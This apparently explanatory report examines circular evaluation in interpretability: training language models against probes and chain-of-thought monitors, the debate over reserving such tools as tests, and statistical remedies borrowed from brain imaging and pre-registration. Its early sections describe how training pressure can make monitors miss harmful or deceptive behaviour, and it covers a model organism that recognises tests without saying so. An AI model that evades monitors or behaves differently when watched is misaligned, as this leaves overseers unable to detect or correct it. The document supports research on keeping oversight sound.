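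Another of their experiments shows the opposite arrangement. To test their methods on planted habits, such as excessive cheerfulness or constant mentions of goblins, they had GPT-4.1-mini write both the training examples and the examples that defined the steering vectors. GPT-4.1-mini also judged whether the trained model still had the habit. For the goblin habit, at least, they could have used a word search instead.

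### What a frozen probe can show

When the probe stayed frozen in the harmfulness experiment, the training loss reached zero, meaning that the probe classified none of the answers as harmful. But the average StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe, so the zero loss shows only that the optimisation succeeded, as in the toy network with two coordinates. For comparison, ordinary Llama 3 scored 0.09 on one set of harmful requests, and 0.76 after losing its refusals.

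A frozen probe can still be informative if researchers measure how well it ranks examples. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If training lowers every score by the same amount, the AUROC does not change, although a fixed cut-off may no longer flag anything. In the harmfulness experiment, the scores of harmful and harmless texts fell together in roughly this way. Wehner and Fritz suspect the same happened in their experiment. After supervised training with the probe as a penalty, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after training without the penalty.

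The share of answers that a probe flags is computed from the probe alone, so it is a circular grade for a model trained against that probe. Computing an AUROC also requires labels from another source. If those labels are sound, the AUROC tests whether the probe still works, which a developer needs to know before using the probe as a monitor. The AUROC does not measure how often the model misbehaves.

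Prasad and colleagues kept using their probes as a monitor. The monitoring probes stayed frozen, and training did not reward or penalise their scores. On the trained model, 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were false, according to Gemini, and they caught 56% to 61% of all false claims. Before training, the probe that judges claims had an AUROC of 0.94. We can't tell from that figure whether training weakened the monitor, because AUROC is a different measure and Gemini, not the first probe, had marked out the claims. Running the whole monitor on the original model with the same cut-off would give a fair comparison.

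Their evidence about the reward probes is better. They used these probes to pick the best of 32 attempted corrections, once with the probes reading the frozen copy of the original model and once with them reading the trained model. Gemini judged about the same share of the chosen corrections successful in both cases. The probes could therefore still rank corrections, even after being used to shape the model for 360 steps. This evidence is sound because Gemini, rather than the probes, judged the chosen corrections.

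### What a refitted probe can show

After training, the researchers behind the harmfulness experiment fitted new linear probes on each model and tested them on texts they had held out. These are the results for models trained against a single linear probe:

| Probe during training | Harmful answers afterwards | Refitted AUROC, Mistral | Refitted AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Common | 0.88 | 0.89 |
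| Frozen | Still common | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | Much reduced | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained at every step | Much reduced | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The refitted probes worked equally well whether or not the model had stopped giving harmful answers. A probe's high AUROC shows that the information is present but not how the model uses it, so only the behavioural scores show which training method worked.

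The researchers conclude that training against probes need not prevent later monitoring. The evidence supports this for the kind of text they tested, but the harmful and harmless texts came from BeaverTails, so the trained model was reading text it had not written. Monitoring a model in use may be harder, because it requires spotting harm in the model's own answers, where training had changed the behaviour.

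In one example, the trained Llama answered a harmful request with a harmless dessert recipe, and a refitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in that recipe. The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable. It also suggests that the probe responds partly to words associated with harm, which would produce false alarms.

Results on other texts were mixed. On a dataset that the researchers had used for neither training nor grading, refitted harmfulness probes had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99, close to the original models' 0.95 and 0.98. Dishonesty probes did worse on MASK, the benchmark that showed the improvement in honesty. Their AUROC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards, so they were already weak and training did little further damage.

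Each figure also comes from the best-performing layer, so it can hide losses in other layers. When the researchers retrained the probe at every step, some later layers became harder to read even though the best one did not. This matters little to a developer who can refit probes on all layers, but it might matter more to one who relies on a particular layer.

In the toxicity experiment, Wehner and Fritz compared refitted probes with held-out probes, which they had fitted on the original model but never used in training. The table gives the AUROCs after preference training.

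| What chose the preferred replies | Toxic replies | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, probes detected toxicity more easily in the models that probes had helped to train. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model preserves the features the probe detects because it needs them to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. This explanation is doubtful, because the probe was used only before training began. Both versions of preference training used only pairs of texts, and the loss did not include the model's activations.

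Chance is also a plausible explanation for the drop in AUROC. If the AUROC was calculated from 100 replies, as the toxicity rate was, only 11 of the classifier-trained model's replies were toxic. An AUROC of 0.77 would then have a standard error of about 0.09. The result also comes from a single training run. Even if the drop is real, the model may not have lost information about toxicity, since a linear probe can miss information that has changed form.

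Held-out probes are also only partly independent of the training probes. They were not used to train the language model, and they point in quite different directions from the training probes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25. But both sets of probes were fitted to the same classifier's labels, read the same layer and are linear. A systematic error in the classifier's toxicity labels would affect all of them.

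Refitting an interpretability tool to the trained model does not always fully restore its effect. Bhalla and colleagues used a steering vector for refusals during training and found that it had less effect on the trained model than on models trained in other ways. A new vector computed from the trained model was also weaker, but by less. The vector kept more of its effect when they applied it to the rejected answers during training instead of the chosen ones, so the damage depended partly on how they used it.

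### The dispute over reserving interpretability as a test

In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the process that produced it or the technique they use to inspect that process. His reason was that developers rely on the technique to detect misbehavior, and training on it would make them lose that ability where they most need it.

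Critics have applied this argument to Goodfire, which they expect to help frontier AI companies train on internal signals. One of them also objected that the burden of proof would likely fall on those who think a technique damages monitoring. Developers tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has shown such damage, so a method could spread before anyone has a check they know it hasn't compromised.

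Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, answered the critics in February 2026 in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*. He argued that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and that there is no reason in principle to accept behaviour as a target but reject internals. He added that internal signals might capture things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it was being watched. He also doubted that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as a test set, since he knew of no lie detector he trusted. He did not endorse training frontier models on their internals, and thought research should determine how much damage such training does.

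Nanda expected that after training a model against a frozen probe, researchers could probably fit a new probe that worked. He thought retraining the probe regularly would probably make the training more effective, but it worried him more because it puts pressure on the model's readability itself. The harmfulness experiment, published in September, supports both expectations but provides only weak evidence about his worry. Retraining the probe at every step lowered AUROC by at most 0.04 on the best layer, but the experiment lasted only 50 steps, and a frontier model would undergo far more training.

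In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, describes when such training might be safe. He agrees with Mowshowitz that the straightforward version is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but he makes an exception for systems that store beliefs and desires separately, as he thinks the brain does. A person can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must turn beliefs into rewards. Those rewards change what the person wants but do not directly change the beliefs. In such a system, an interpretability tool that read only the beliefs would therefore stay accurate.

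Byrnes soon added that even if the reward can't alter the beliefs, it can make some existing plans, including ones the tool assesses incorrectly, more common than others. In the terms of the worked examples, separating the two parts removes the direct training effect but leaves a selection effect.

Goodfire's reward probes partly meet his condition. They read a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not change the activations that a given text produced there. Training could change which texts the model wrote, so errors in the probes' scores could still influence the model. The monitor, however, reads the trained model, which has no such separation between beliefs and desires.

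Prasad and colleagues defend their method on similar grounds. They say the frozen copy and the extra scores for natural, relevant text made it easier for the model to learn the intended behaviour than to exploit the probe, though they add that more optimisation might change this. The count of false claims came from Gemini rather than the reward probes, so their results support this defence to the extent that Gemini's verdicts are right.

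The argument resumed in July 2026, when Goodfire announced a private test of Silico, a platform for training language models, and described using it to reproduce the probe-reward method. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a post written in response, rejects blanket objections to training on internals. One view in the discussion around it is that the real danger is training on every reliable method until none is left. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, from April, also tentatively favours being more open to training on proxies for good behaviour, while accepting that some of the training pressure will hide bad behaviour instead of removing it.

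These views suggest a compromise: developers could train on some tools and reserve others. In one version, they would keep most tools out of the training loss, use some to compare training methods, and save the best for a final check. If the model failed that check, they would treat the failure as a reason to stop rather than train the model to pass.

How well a reserved tool works as a check depends on how much it has in common with the tool used in training. In the worked example with 1,000 features, a second method kept most of the excess when its errors had a correlation of 0.8 with the first method's. A reserved linear probe with the same labels as the training probe could fail in similar ways. A different kind of tool, built from other labels, would be a better check. Nanda, arguing in favour of training on internals, makes the related point that interpretability includes more than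 one technique, so breaking linear probes might leave other methods intact. No one can rely on that without testing each reserved method on models trained against the others.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes a different safeguard, in which developers would evaluate the version of the model from before the interpretability training and release it alongside the new one. This evaluation would not be circular, but it would not show whether the new version, which most people would presumably use, is as safe.

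The four experiments can't settle the dispute, because they mostly concern behaviour that shows in a model's answers. A classifier can spot toxic text, a search engine can help expose a false claim, and a string search finds bold type. These checks reveal when training against a probe fails. Critics want to reserve interpretability for detecting hidden motives and lies, which such checks may miss. MASK comes closest to this case, since it compares a model's statements under pressure with its stated beliefs. In a harder test, researchers would train models with a known hidden objective against one set of probes, then ask people with only the reserved tools to identify which models still have it.

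Reserving a tool for evaluation also requires careful records, as developers have found with the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training this reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal, and publish measurements of how well they can monitor it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several lapses. A technical error exposed some of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning to the training signal, as the model's system card reported. A second error affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. During that time, anyone who assumed the reasoning was untouched by training would have wrongly believed their test was independent.

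## Held-out selection and independent localizers

Brain researchers have two main ways to keep selection separate from measurement, and developers can use both. They can divide their data and select on only one part, or they can run a separate scan, called a localizer, to choose a region before the main experiment.

### A policy for choosing what to measure

Along with their 2009 survey, Kriegeskorte and colleagues published a policy for avoiding circular analysis. A researcher works through it in order:

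1. Analyse everything, if that answers the question. A map that tests every voxel and corrects for the number of tests involves no selection.
2. If the question requires a closer look at a few voxels, show that the way of choosing them would be independent of the final measurement if there were no real effect. In that case, use all the data for both.
3. Otherwise, divide the data, choose the voxels on one part and measure them on the other.
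4. If there is no way to divide the data, simulate how the selection distorts the result and correct for it. As a last resort, publish the result and mark every biased figure as biased.

The second step puts the burden of proof on the researcher, because selection effects are hard to foresee and failing to think of one is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Choosing voxels by anatomy meets this burden easily, since noise in the activity measurements can't affect the outline of the amygdala. A researcher who chooses voxels by their activity has to argue that the selection doesn't bias the result. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also suggest running the whole analysis on random data. If an effect appears, the analysis has a problem, but the absence of an effect doesn't prove that the analysis is sound.

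The first three steps carry over to models as follows:

| Step | SAE features | Probe layers | Input features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse everything | Test every feature and correct for the number of tests | Report a probe's accuracy at every layer | Report the importance of every input |
| Show independence | Choose features from the autoencoder's weights, without labelled texts | Use a depth that earlier work identified | Use a list that experts wrote before seeing the data |
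| Divide the data | Choose features on some documents and score them on others | Choose the layer on some prompts and test it on others | Choose inputs on some examples and test them on others |

A developer can easily analyse every layer by plotting the accuracy at each one. This works less well for tens of thousands of SAE features, because the features that pass a test corrected for multiple comparisons will still have scores that are too high, as the correlations in whole-brain maps were.

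### Comparisons that only look independent

Suppose a developer wants to know whether SAE features that are active on both honest and deceptive texts respond more to one than to the other. The developer selects features by the sum of their two average activations, A + B, and tests the difference, A − B. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, meaning that the products of corresponding weights add up to zero, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that orthogonal weights do not guarantee that the test is independent of the selection.

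If σ is the standard deviation of a feature's activation from one text to the next, and the developer has n_A honest and n_B deceptive texts, then the noise in the sum and the noise in the difference have covariance

σ² (1/n_A − 1/n_B).

The correlation between the sum and the difference of the two groups' averages is zero only if the groups are the same size. With 400 honest texts and 100 deceptive ones, the average over the deceptive texts is twice as noisy, so if a feature has an unusually high sum, it is probably because that average is high by chance. The correlation in this case is −0.6.

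Suppose 1,000 features all have the same true activation on both kinds of text, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The feature with the highest sum will appear to respond more strongly to deceptive texts, on average by 0.22σ. That difference would be significant at the 0.05 level in an ordinary test about half the time, and the developer would then report a deception feature that doesn't exist. If the developer instead used 250 texts of each kind, the false positive rate would return to 5%.

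Real features differ in their true activation, so selection depends less on noise. But unequal groups are common, and measurements that depend on one another can cause the same bias even when the groups are equal.

Keeping only the features that differ between the groups also introduces bias, even if the selection ignores the direction of the difference. It discards features whose measured difference is close to zero, so an ordinary test on the rest finds too many effects in both directions.

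### Dividing the data

Two parts of a data set are independent for this purpose if their noise is unrelated. In fMRI, noise drifts slowly, so images taken a few seconds apart share some of it. Assigning alternate images to different parts therefore doesn't make the parts independent, even though no image is in both. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend assigning alternate scanner runs instead. The equivalent for a language model is to keep all the tokens of a document in the same part, and likewise all the prompts written from one template.

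A researcher may do anything with the data reserved for selection, including fitting very complicated models to them, but must not return to selection after looking at the data reserved for testing. The data used for selection can't also be used for the test. However, the researcher can then test a specific claim about the selected voxels, which usually takes less data than testing a general one.

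Cross-validation makes better use of a small data set because every example contributes to a test. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts, and in each of five rounds selects voxels or features using four parts and tests them on the fifth. The selection has to be redone in every round using only that round's four parts, because a selection made once on all the data has already used every test example. Kriegeskorte and colleagues admit that this is cumbersome, since each round may select different voxels. The average over the rounds therefore measures how well the selection procedure works, not how good any one set of voxels or features is.

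Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect of selecting features before splitting the data into training and test sets. The experiment used eight tabular data sets, three simple kinds of model and five random splits of each data set. Sharma added 150 to 300 columns of pure noise to each data set and used a statistical test to pick the 25 columns most closely associated with the label. One version of the test used only the training rows, while the other used every row, including the labels of the test rows.

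Selecting on all the rows raised the AUROC by an average of 1.93 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 3.39). The increase was about 2.5 points for logistic regression and for a nearest-neighbour method, but only 0.74 for random forests, which can learn to ignore irrelevant columns. It reached 4.94 points on a set of iris measurements and was negligible on a breast cancer data set, where the models were already close to perfect. Including the test rows, without their labels, when scaling the columns made almost no difference.

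An increase of two points is small compared with the brain-imaging example, in which random numbers produced more than 90% accuracy. Most of Sharma's data sets contained strong real signals, which left little room for improvement, and there were only a few hundred candidates to select from. The bias grows with the number of candidates, so a developer who chooses among tens of thousands of SAE features can't assume that the bias will be about two points.

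### A four-way split and a leaking one

Interpretability work usually involves more than one choice, so splitting the data into two parts may not be enough. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) used four parts in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. They studied models built from a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, later trees tend to reuse whichever one an early tree happened to use. SHAP then gives that input most of the credit, although another training run might have favoured the other. To get steadier explanations, they trained 200 models independently, kept up to 30 that were accurate and varied, and averaged their SHAP values.

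Their synthetic data sets had 5,000 examples each, divided as follows:

| Part | Share | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 56% | 2,800 | Fit the models |
| Validation | 16% | 800 | Decide which models are accurate enough to keep |
| Explanation | 8% | 400 | Compute the SHAP values |
| Test | 20% | 1,000 | Measure the prediction error |

Reserving a separate part of the data for explanations is unusual. A model may have memorised some of its training examples, and SHAP values computed on those examples would give credit to the inputs it used to memorise them. The validation examples are also unsuitable, because the researchers kept the models that did well on them. A developer working with sparse autoencoders could do the same by using a separate set of documents for each of four steps: training the autoencoder, choosing features, describing them and scoring the descriptions.

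Parts with different names aren't necessarily separate. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) explain pictures with rules written by experts. For example, a bumblebee must not have dense hair on its hind legs. Detectors look for each concept in the picture. Because they make mistakes, the method estimates their error rates from labelled images and uses these rates to decide which rule best fits a new picture.

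Mirhaji and colleagues graded the chosen rules on 600 photographs of bees set aside as an explanation test. They acknowledge that all 600 were also in the pool they had used to estimate the error rates. This overlap alone may have done little harm, because they took only 14 independent numbers from the pool (two for each of four concepts and six for the three groups of bees), too few to fit the quirks of 600 photographs closely. The images for training and testing the concept detectors also came from overlapping sources, which could matter more.

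The bee test had another weakness that a clean split would not have fixed. Each group of bees had only one rule, and the researchers assigned that rule to every photograph of the group without checking which concepts were visible. A system could therefore get a perfect score by recognising the group. The best network chose the expected rule for 98.2% of the photographs, but this doesn't show that it found the hairs or the pollen.

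### Correcting for selection without dividing the data

Some analyses have no separate data to hold out. A saliency map explains a network's output for one image, so the same pixels must be used both to select the highlighted region and to test whether it is meaningful. Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, call double dipping unavoidable in this situation. They use selective inference, which doesn't split the data and instead measures how unusual the result is among only those data sets that would have led to the same selection.

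In the earlier example of 1,000 features worth 0.70 each, scored with errors of standard deviation 0.05, suppose the winner scores 0.86 and the runner-up 0.85. A feature worth 0.70 would score at least 0.86 about 7 times in 10,000, so an ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.0007. But the developer is testing this feature only because it won, and to win it had to score above 0.85. When a feature worth 0.70 scores above 0.85, it scores at least 0.86 about half the time, so the corrected p-value is 0.51.

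If the runner-up had scored only 0.78, the corrected p-value would have been about 0.01, because features of average quality rarely win by that much. When all 1,000 features are equally good, the winner passes an ordinary test for being better than 0.70, at the 0.05 level, almost every time, but passes the corrected test 5% of the time.

Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, apply the same idea to images. They treat each picture as a true signal plus normally distributed noise, and compare it with a reference picture, such as a scan of a healthy brain. The salient region M is the set of pixels whose saliency exceeds a threshold. The hypotheses are:

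- H₀: averaged over M, the true signal is the same in both pictures.
- H₁: averaged over M, the true signal differs.

The test statistic T is the difference between the two observed averages. The ordinary p-value treats M as if someone had chosen it in advance. The selective p-value is

p = P( |T| ≥ |T observed|, given that the network highlights the same region M ).

To calculate it, Miwa and colleagues also hold fixed everything in the two pictures that doesn't affect T, which leaves only one number to vary. They vary it and record the ranges in which the network still highlights exactly the same pixels. Many image networks are built from piecewise linear operations such as ReLU, so the ends of these ranges can be calculated exactly. T then follows a normal distribution truncated to these ranges.

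They checked the error rates on pictures of pure noise, using 1,000 pairs at each of four sizes from 64 to 4,096 pixels. The corrected test kept false positives to the intended 5%, while the uncorrected test exceeded it. Nishino and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,000 random graphs per setting. A cruder remedy, correcting for every region the network could have highlighted, also controls false positives. But a picture with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions, which made this correction so strict that it detected the fewest real differences.

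For a brain scan without a tumour, the uncorrected p-value was 0.00 and the corrected one was 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, the corrected p-value was 0.0002, so the real finding remained significant after correction.

In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues wrote that methods for modelling the effect of selection had yet to be developed. Selective inference now provides one for the fourth step of their policy, but its null hypothesis is about the image, not the network. If a network relied on a hospital's mark in the corner of a scan, the region would rightly test as significant because the mark differs from the reference. Nishino and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee holds however the network was trained, so a network trained to produce tidy saliency maps could have valid p-values for regions that don't explain its predictions.

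### The separate scan that fixes a region

A localizer is a short scan that finds a region in one person's brain so that another experiment can study it. To find the fusiform face area, for example, researchers show the person faces and objects, then mark the voxels in a fold on the underside of the brain that respond much more to faces than to objects. In the main experiment, they show new pictures and average the activity of the marked voxels. Noise that helped a voxel get selected does not carry over to the new measurements.

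Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, defend this practice partly because brains differ in shape. A region that is easy to find in each person can lie at different coordinates in different people, so averaging at fixed coordinates mixes it with its neighbours. They also argue that testing a handful of regions instead of tens of thousands of voxels makes small effects detectable. Many researchers who test all the voxels seem to find the necessary corrections for multiple comparisons too strict. Of 1,705 articles in one database that reported significance values for brain locations, 49% gave only uncorrected values.

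Their best example is a 1998 study by Epstein and Kanwisher. A first experiment found an area that responded more strongly to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. The response might have come from the layout of the rooms or from the many objects in them. In a second experiment, the researchers measured the same area while people saw furnished rooms, the same rooms empty, and the furniture alone, rearranged at random. Empty rooms produced as strong a response as furnished ones, which pointed to the layout. The second experiment could have contradicted the first because the researchers had already fixed the voxels.

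### Objections to localizers

Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) argued in *A critique of functional localisers* that a separate scan can be unnecessary and can lead to a biased and overly restricted account of the brain. They prefer a factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another in a single experiment. For example, an experiment could show faces and objects, each in familiar and unfamiliar versions. Comparing faces with objects would find the region, and comparing familiar with unfamiliar versions would test its response to familiarity.

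Saxe and colleagues answered that a localizer need not narrow researchers' view, because they can study several regions together and add a whole-brain analysis. They also objected that a factorial design gives a biased estimate of the effect used to find the region. In the example, the response to faces would look too strong, because researchers would have chosen the voxels partly on the basis of noise in that response.

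Friston and Henson (2006), in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, replied that nobody would use the face comparison to test itself. They argued that the other comparisons are orthogonal to it and therefore unbiased, because the sum of two independent numbers is independent of their difference. For normally distributed numbers, that is true only if the two have the same variance. With 400 measurements of one condition and 100 of the other, the variances of the averages differ by a factor of four, and the bias from the example of honest and deceptive texts returns. Friston and Henson are right about balanced designs, provided the researcher doesn't need the size of the localizing effect. Epstein and Kanwisher needed it to compare empty rooms with a fair measurement of furnished ones.

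Friston and Henson were also right that the gain in statistical power comes from searching a small part of the brain, which a researcher can do without averaging over a region or running a separate scan. They added that analyzing all the data together is more efficient than splitting them. This matters when scanner time is expensive, but less so for a language model, which can process another thousand texts at little cost.

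Their objection about context is harder to set aside. Researchers who use a fixed region assume that the same voxels do the same job whatever else the person is doing. But faces may engage different regions if people view them during a memory task in the localizer and during a different task in the main experiment. A study confined to one region would also miss the same response elsewhere. Friston and Henson pointed out that comparing faces with objects activates several areas besides the fusiform face area, which is usually the only one non-specialists name. They suspected that researchers would eventually abandon the approach.

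### Localizers in language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted localizers from brain research to find language-selective units in language models. Here the localizer is a set of texts used only to choose units, for instance by comparing each unit's activations on sentences and on material that isn't language. The researcher then studies the chosen units with other texts and tasks.

Researchers can run a stronger follow-up test on a model than with a brain scanner, because they can disable the chosen units and measure how much worse the model performs. Task performance is a different kind of measurement from the activations used to select the units. As a control, researchers should also disable the same number of other units, since removing any large group may do damage. Ideally, the control units should be about as active as the chosen ones, because the localizer may simply have picked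 units with large activations, whose removal would disrupt almost any task.

Models also make it easier to answer the objection that a localizer hides the rest of the system. A researcher can record every unit and disable groups that the localizer did not select. If disabling those groups harms language performance as much as disabling the selected units, the localizer has found only part of the system, or the wrong part.

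Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used held-out selection across two versions of a model. They wanted to know whether interpretability tools can detect when a model recognises a test but doesn't mention this in its reasoning. Such tools normally can't be checked because there is no record of what the model recognised, so the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave both the sign and any mention of testing out of its reasoning.

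The sign depends on what the model believes about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers when the instructions only identified the model, and in 94.3% when they also said the conversation was a test. Donnelly and colleagues could then use the sign as the correct answer when grading the tools.

The researchers built all the tools on the original model, before it had learned the sign. For each of ten linear probes, at each of 11 points in the text, they chose the best layer using held-out labels. A language model produced these labels by looking for talk of testing in the original model's reasoning. The researchers then applied the probes to the trained model without changing the probes or the layers. For another tool, which translates activations into likely words, they used layers 24 to 58, a range that an earlier paper had identified.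 Under the policy, the probes relied on divided data, while the range of layers was independent from the start.

None of the tools reliably identified which answers would contain the sign. Searching the trained model's layers for the best match to the sign would probably have given higher scores, because the highest score across ten probes, 11 points and dozens of layers would be inflated even if every probe were guessing. Fixing the layers in advance removed that inflation.

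Fixing the probe on the original model did not protect against the opposite error, which is missing information that is still there. Training may have moved the information to another layer or changed its direction. Researchers could check by fitting new probes on some of the trained model's answers and testing them on others. If those also failed, the low scores would be less likely to reflect the choice of layer and more likely to hold for linear probes in general.

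### The same method on new data

Kriegeskorte and colleagues concluded that two data sets from the same person can be independent as long as their noise is unrelated, even though the sets share a brain, an experiment and a measurement technique. This rule is reasonable for brains because the experimenters don't use the scanner to shape the brain it measures.

When a developer has used an explanation method to shape a model, it matters whether the evaluation uses the same method, because testing on new documents does not remove the method's fixed errors.

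The study by Caraker and colleagues shows this with a sound four-way split. Their accuracy grade measures how closely the SHAP ranking matches the true importance of the inputs. They defined true importance as equal shares within each group of inputs that carry nearly the same information. Their method trains models in a way that spreads credit across such groups, so it was bound to do well on this grade. They acknowledge this and advise against treating the accuracy figures as independent evidence.

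Their measure of stability doesn't have this flaw, because it compares only the rankings from repeated runs. With a correlation of 0.9 within the groups, the average correlation between rankings was 0.977 for their method and 0.958 for the usual practice of explaining the single best model. Retraining one model with 30 random seeds and averaging the SHAP values also gave 0.977, so the improvement came from averaging over independently trained models, not from the more elaborate selection.

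Fixing a localizer in advance can make matters worse if training then targets that localizer, as happened with the frozen probe in the toy network. Donnelly and colleagues could fairly use fixed probes because their training changed what the model wrote and did not use the probes' readings.

Before working through the policy, a developer should ask whether the grading method, or a closely related one, helped choose the features or supplied any of the training signal. If it did, the grade must come from another source, such as known answers, the model's behaviour or a grader trained without the selector, as EVAL-X was. The developer should still split the data.

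## Pre-registration and the choices left open to the analyst

Even when the data are split, researchers can look at the test results before deciding which measure to report or what counts as success. Pre-registration guards against this by having researchers make a dated record of their hypotheses, measures and analysis before the results exist, often with a public registry such as the Open Science Framework. Readers can later compare that record with the paper.

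*Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2017) describes a simulation that shows why it matters whether analysts choose their analysis before or after seeing the data. The simulation compared groups drawn from the same population, so every significant difference was false, and a single planned test would find one 5% of the time. It then allowed four choices after the data were seen: reporting either of two outcomes or their average, adding ten people per group, dropping one of three conditions, and adjusting for gender. Each choice alone raised the false positive rate to between 8% and 13%. All four together raised it to 61%, because choosing among analyses produces the same selection effect as choosing among features.

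In a registered report, researchers go beyond registering a plan and submit it to a journal for review. The journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result, even a negative one, provided the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

### Whether registration changes results

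*An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Selective reporting probably explains much of this gap, though researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

The evidence for ordinary pre-registration, without a journal's commitment to publish, is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that had no registration. The share of positive results was 69% in the first group and 68% in the second. The pre-registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 people against 116, and more of them included a calculation of the sample size needed. One likely reason for the contrast with registered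 reports is that journals could still reject these studies for their results. Van den Akker and colleagues also counted many results per paper, while the comparison for registered reports counted only the first hypothesis.

Pre-registration can fail to limit an analyst's choices when the plan is vague. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. Registration alone made no detectable difference to either problem, often because the record had too little detail to constrain the analysis. When researchers also filed a detailed analysis plan, the results showed signs of less selective analysis and less publication bias.

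Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. Munafò, Nosek and colleagues (2017), in *A manifesto for reproducible science*, cite a study in which only 13% of clinical trials reported outcomes that fully matched their registration. In defence of pre-registration, nobody could have counted these departures without it. A departure does little harm if researchers disclose it. Van den Akker and colleagues themselves changed one analysis because they realised the planned comparison was unfair, but they reported the result both ways and the change made no difference.

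The most common objection is that a fixed plan stifles discovery. Nelson and colleagues answer that researchers may still explore as much as they like, as long as they label it as exploration. There is some evidence that registered reports do not make research duller. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 reviewers rated them well above comparable papers on rigour and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

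A clinical trial has an obvious deadline for registration, which is before the first patient receives treatment, but setting a deadline is harder in machine learning. Most research on language processing reuses public data, as Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) point out in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, so a researcher can explore the data first and then register a "prediction" that is already known to hold. Collecting new test data is one solution. A developer who is about to shape a model has a better one, which is to register before the training run starts, because that deadline is as clear as a clinical trial's.

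### Seven choices in circuit discovery

Analysts have many choices in interpretability work. Mahale measured their effect on circuits in GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, in *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026). The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale took every option from published software and combined them into 18,480 planned analyses.

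A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator. Each statement specified whether the behaviour is located mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and how widely the circuit spreads. If two competent analysts would file contradictory statements about the same model, a regulator can't rely much on either one.

One of the seven methods for finding circuits crashed every time, which left 15,840 analyses. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required standard. Two of those analyses, picked at random, disagreed 73.2% of the time. The table shows how much disagreement would remain if every analyst made one of the choices the same way.

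| Choice | Options planned | Disagreement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces a disabled component's activation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Method for finding the circuit | 7 | 70.2% |
| How well the circuit must perform | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to corrupt the input | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

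About 48% of the analyses placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. A developer who had designed a network to produce the behaviour in early layers could therefore have found thousands of defensible analyses that agreed, and a critic could have found nearly as many that placed it in late layers.

The 73.2% figure partly reflects circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits with the same number of edges, the disagreement was about 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the discovered circuits do carry information. Circuits of 5,000 edges or more lower the 27% average because they touch so much of the network that they all produce the same statement. At every size up to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. These results come from one small model and one task, and Mahale does not claim that they hold for larger models.

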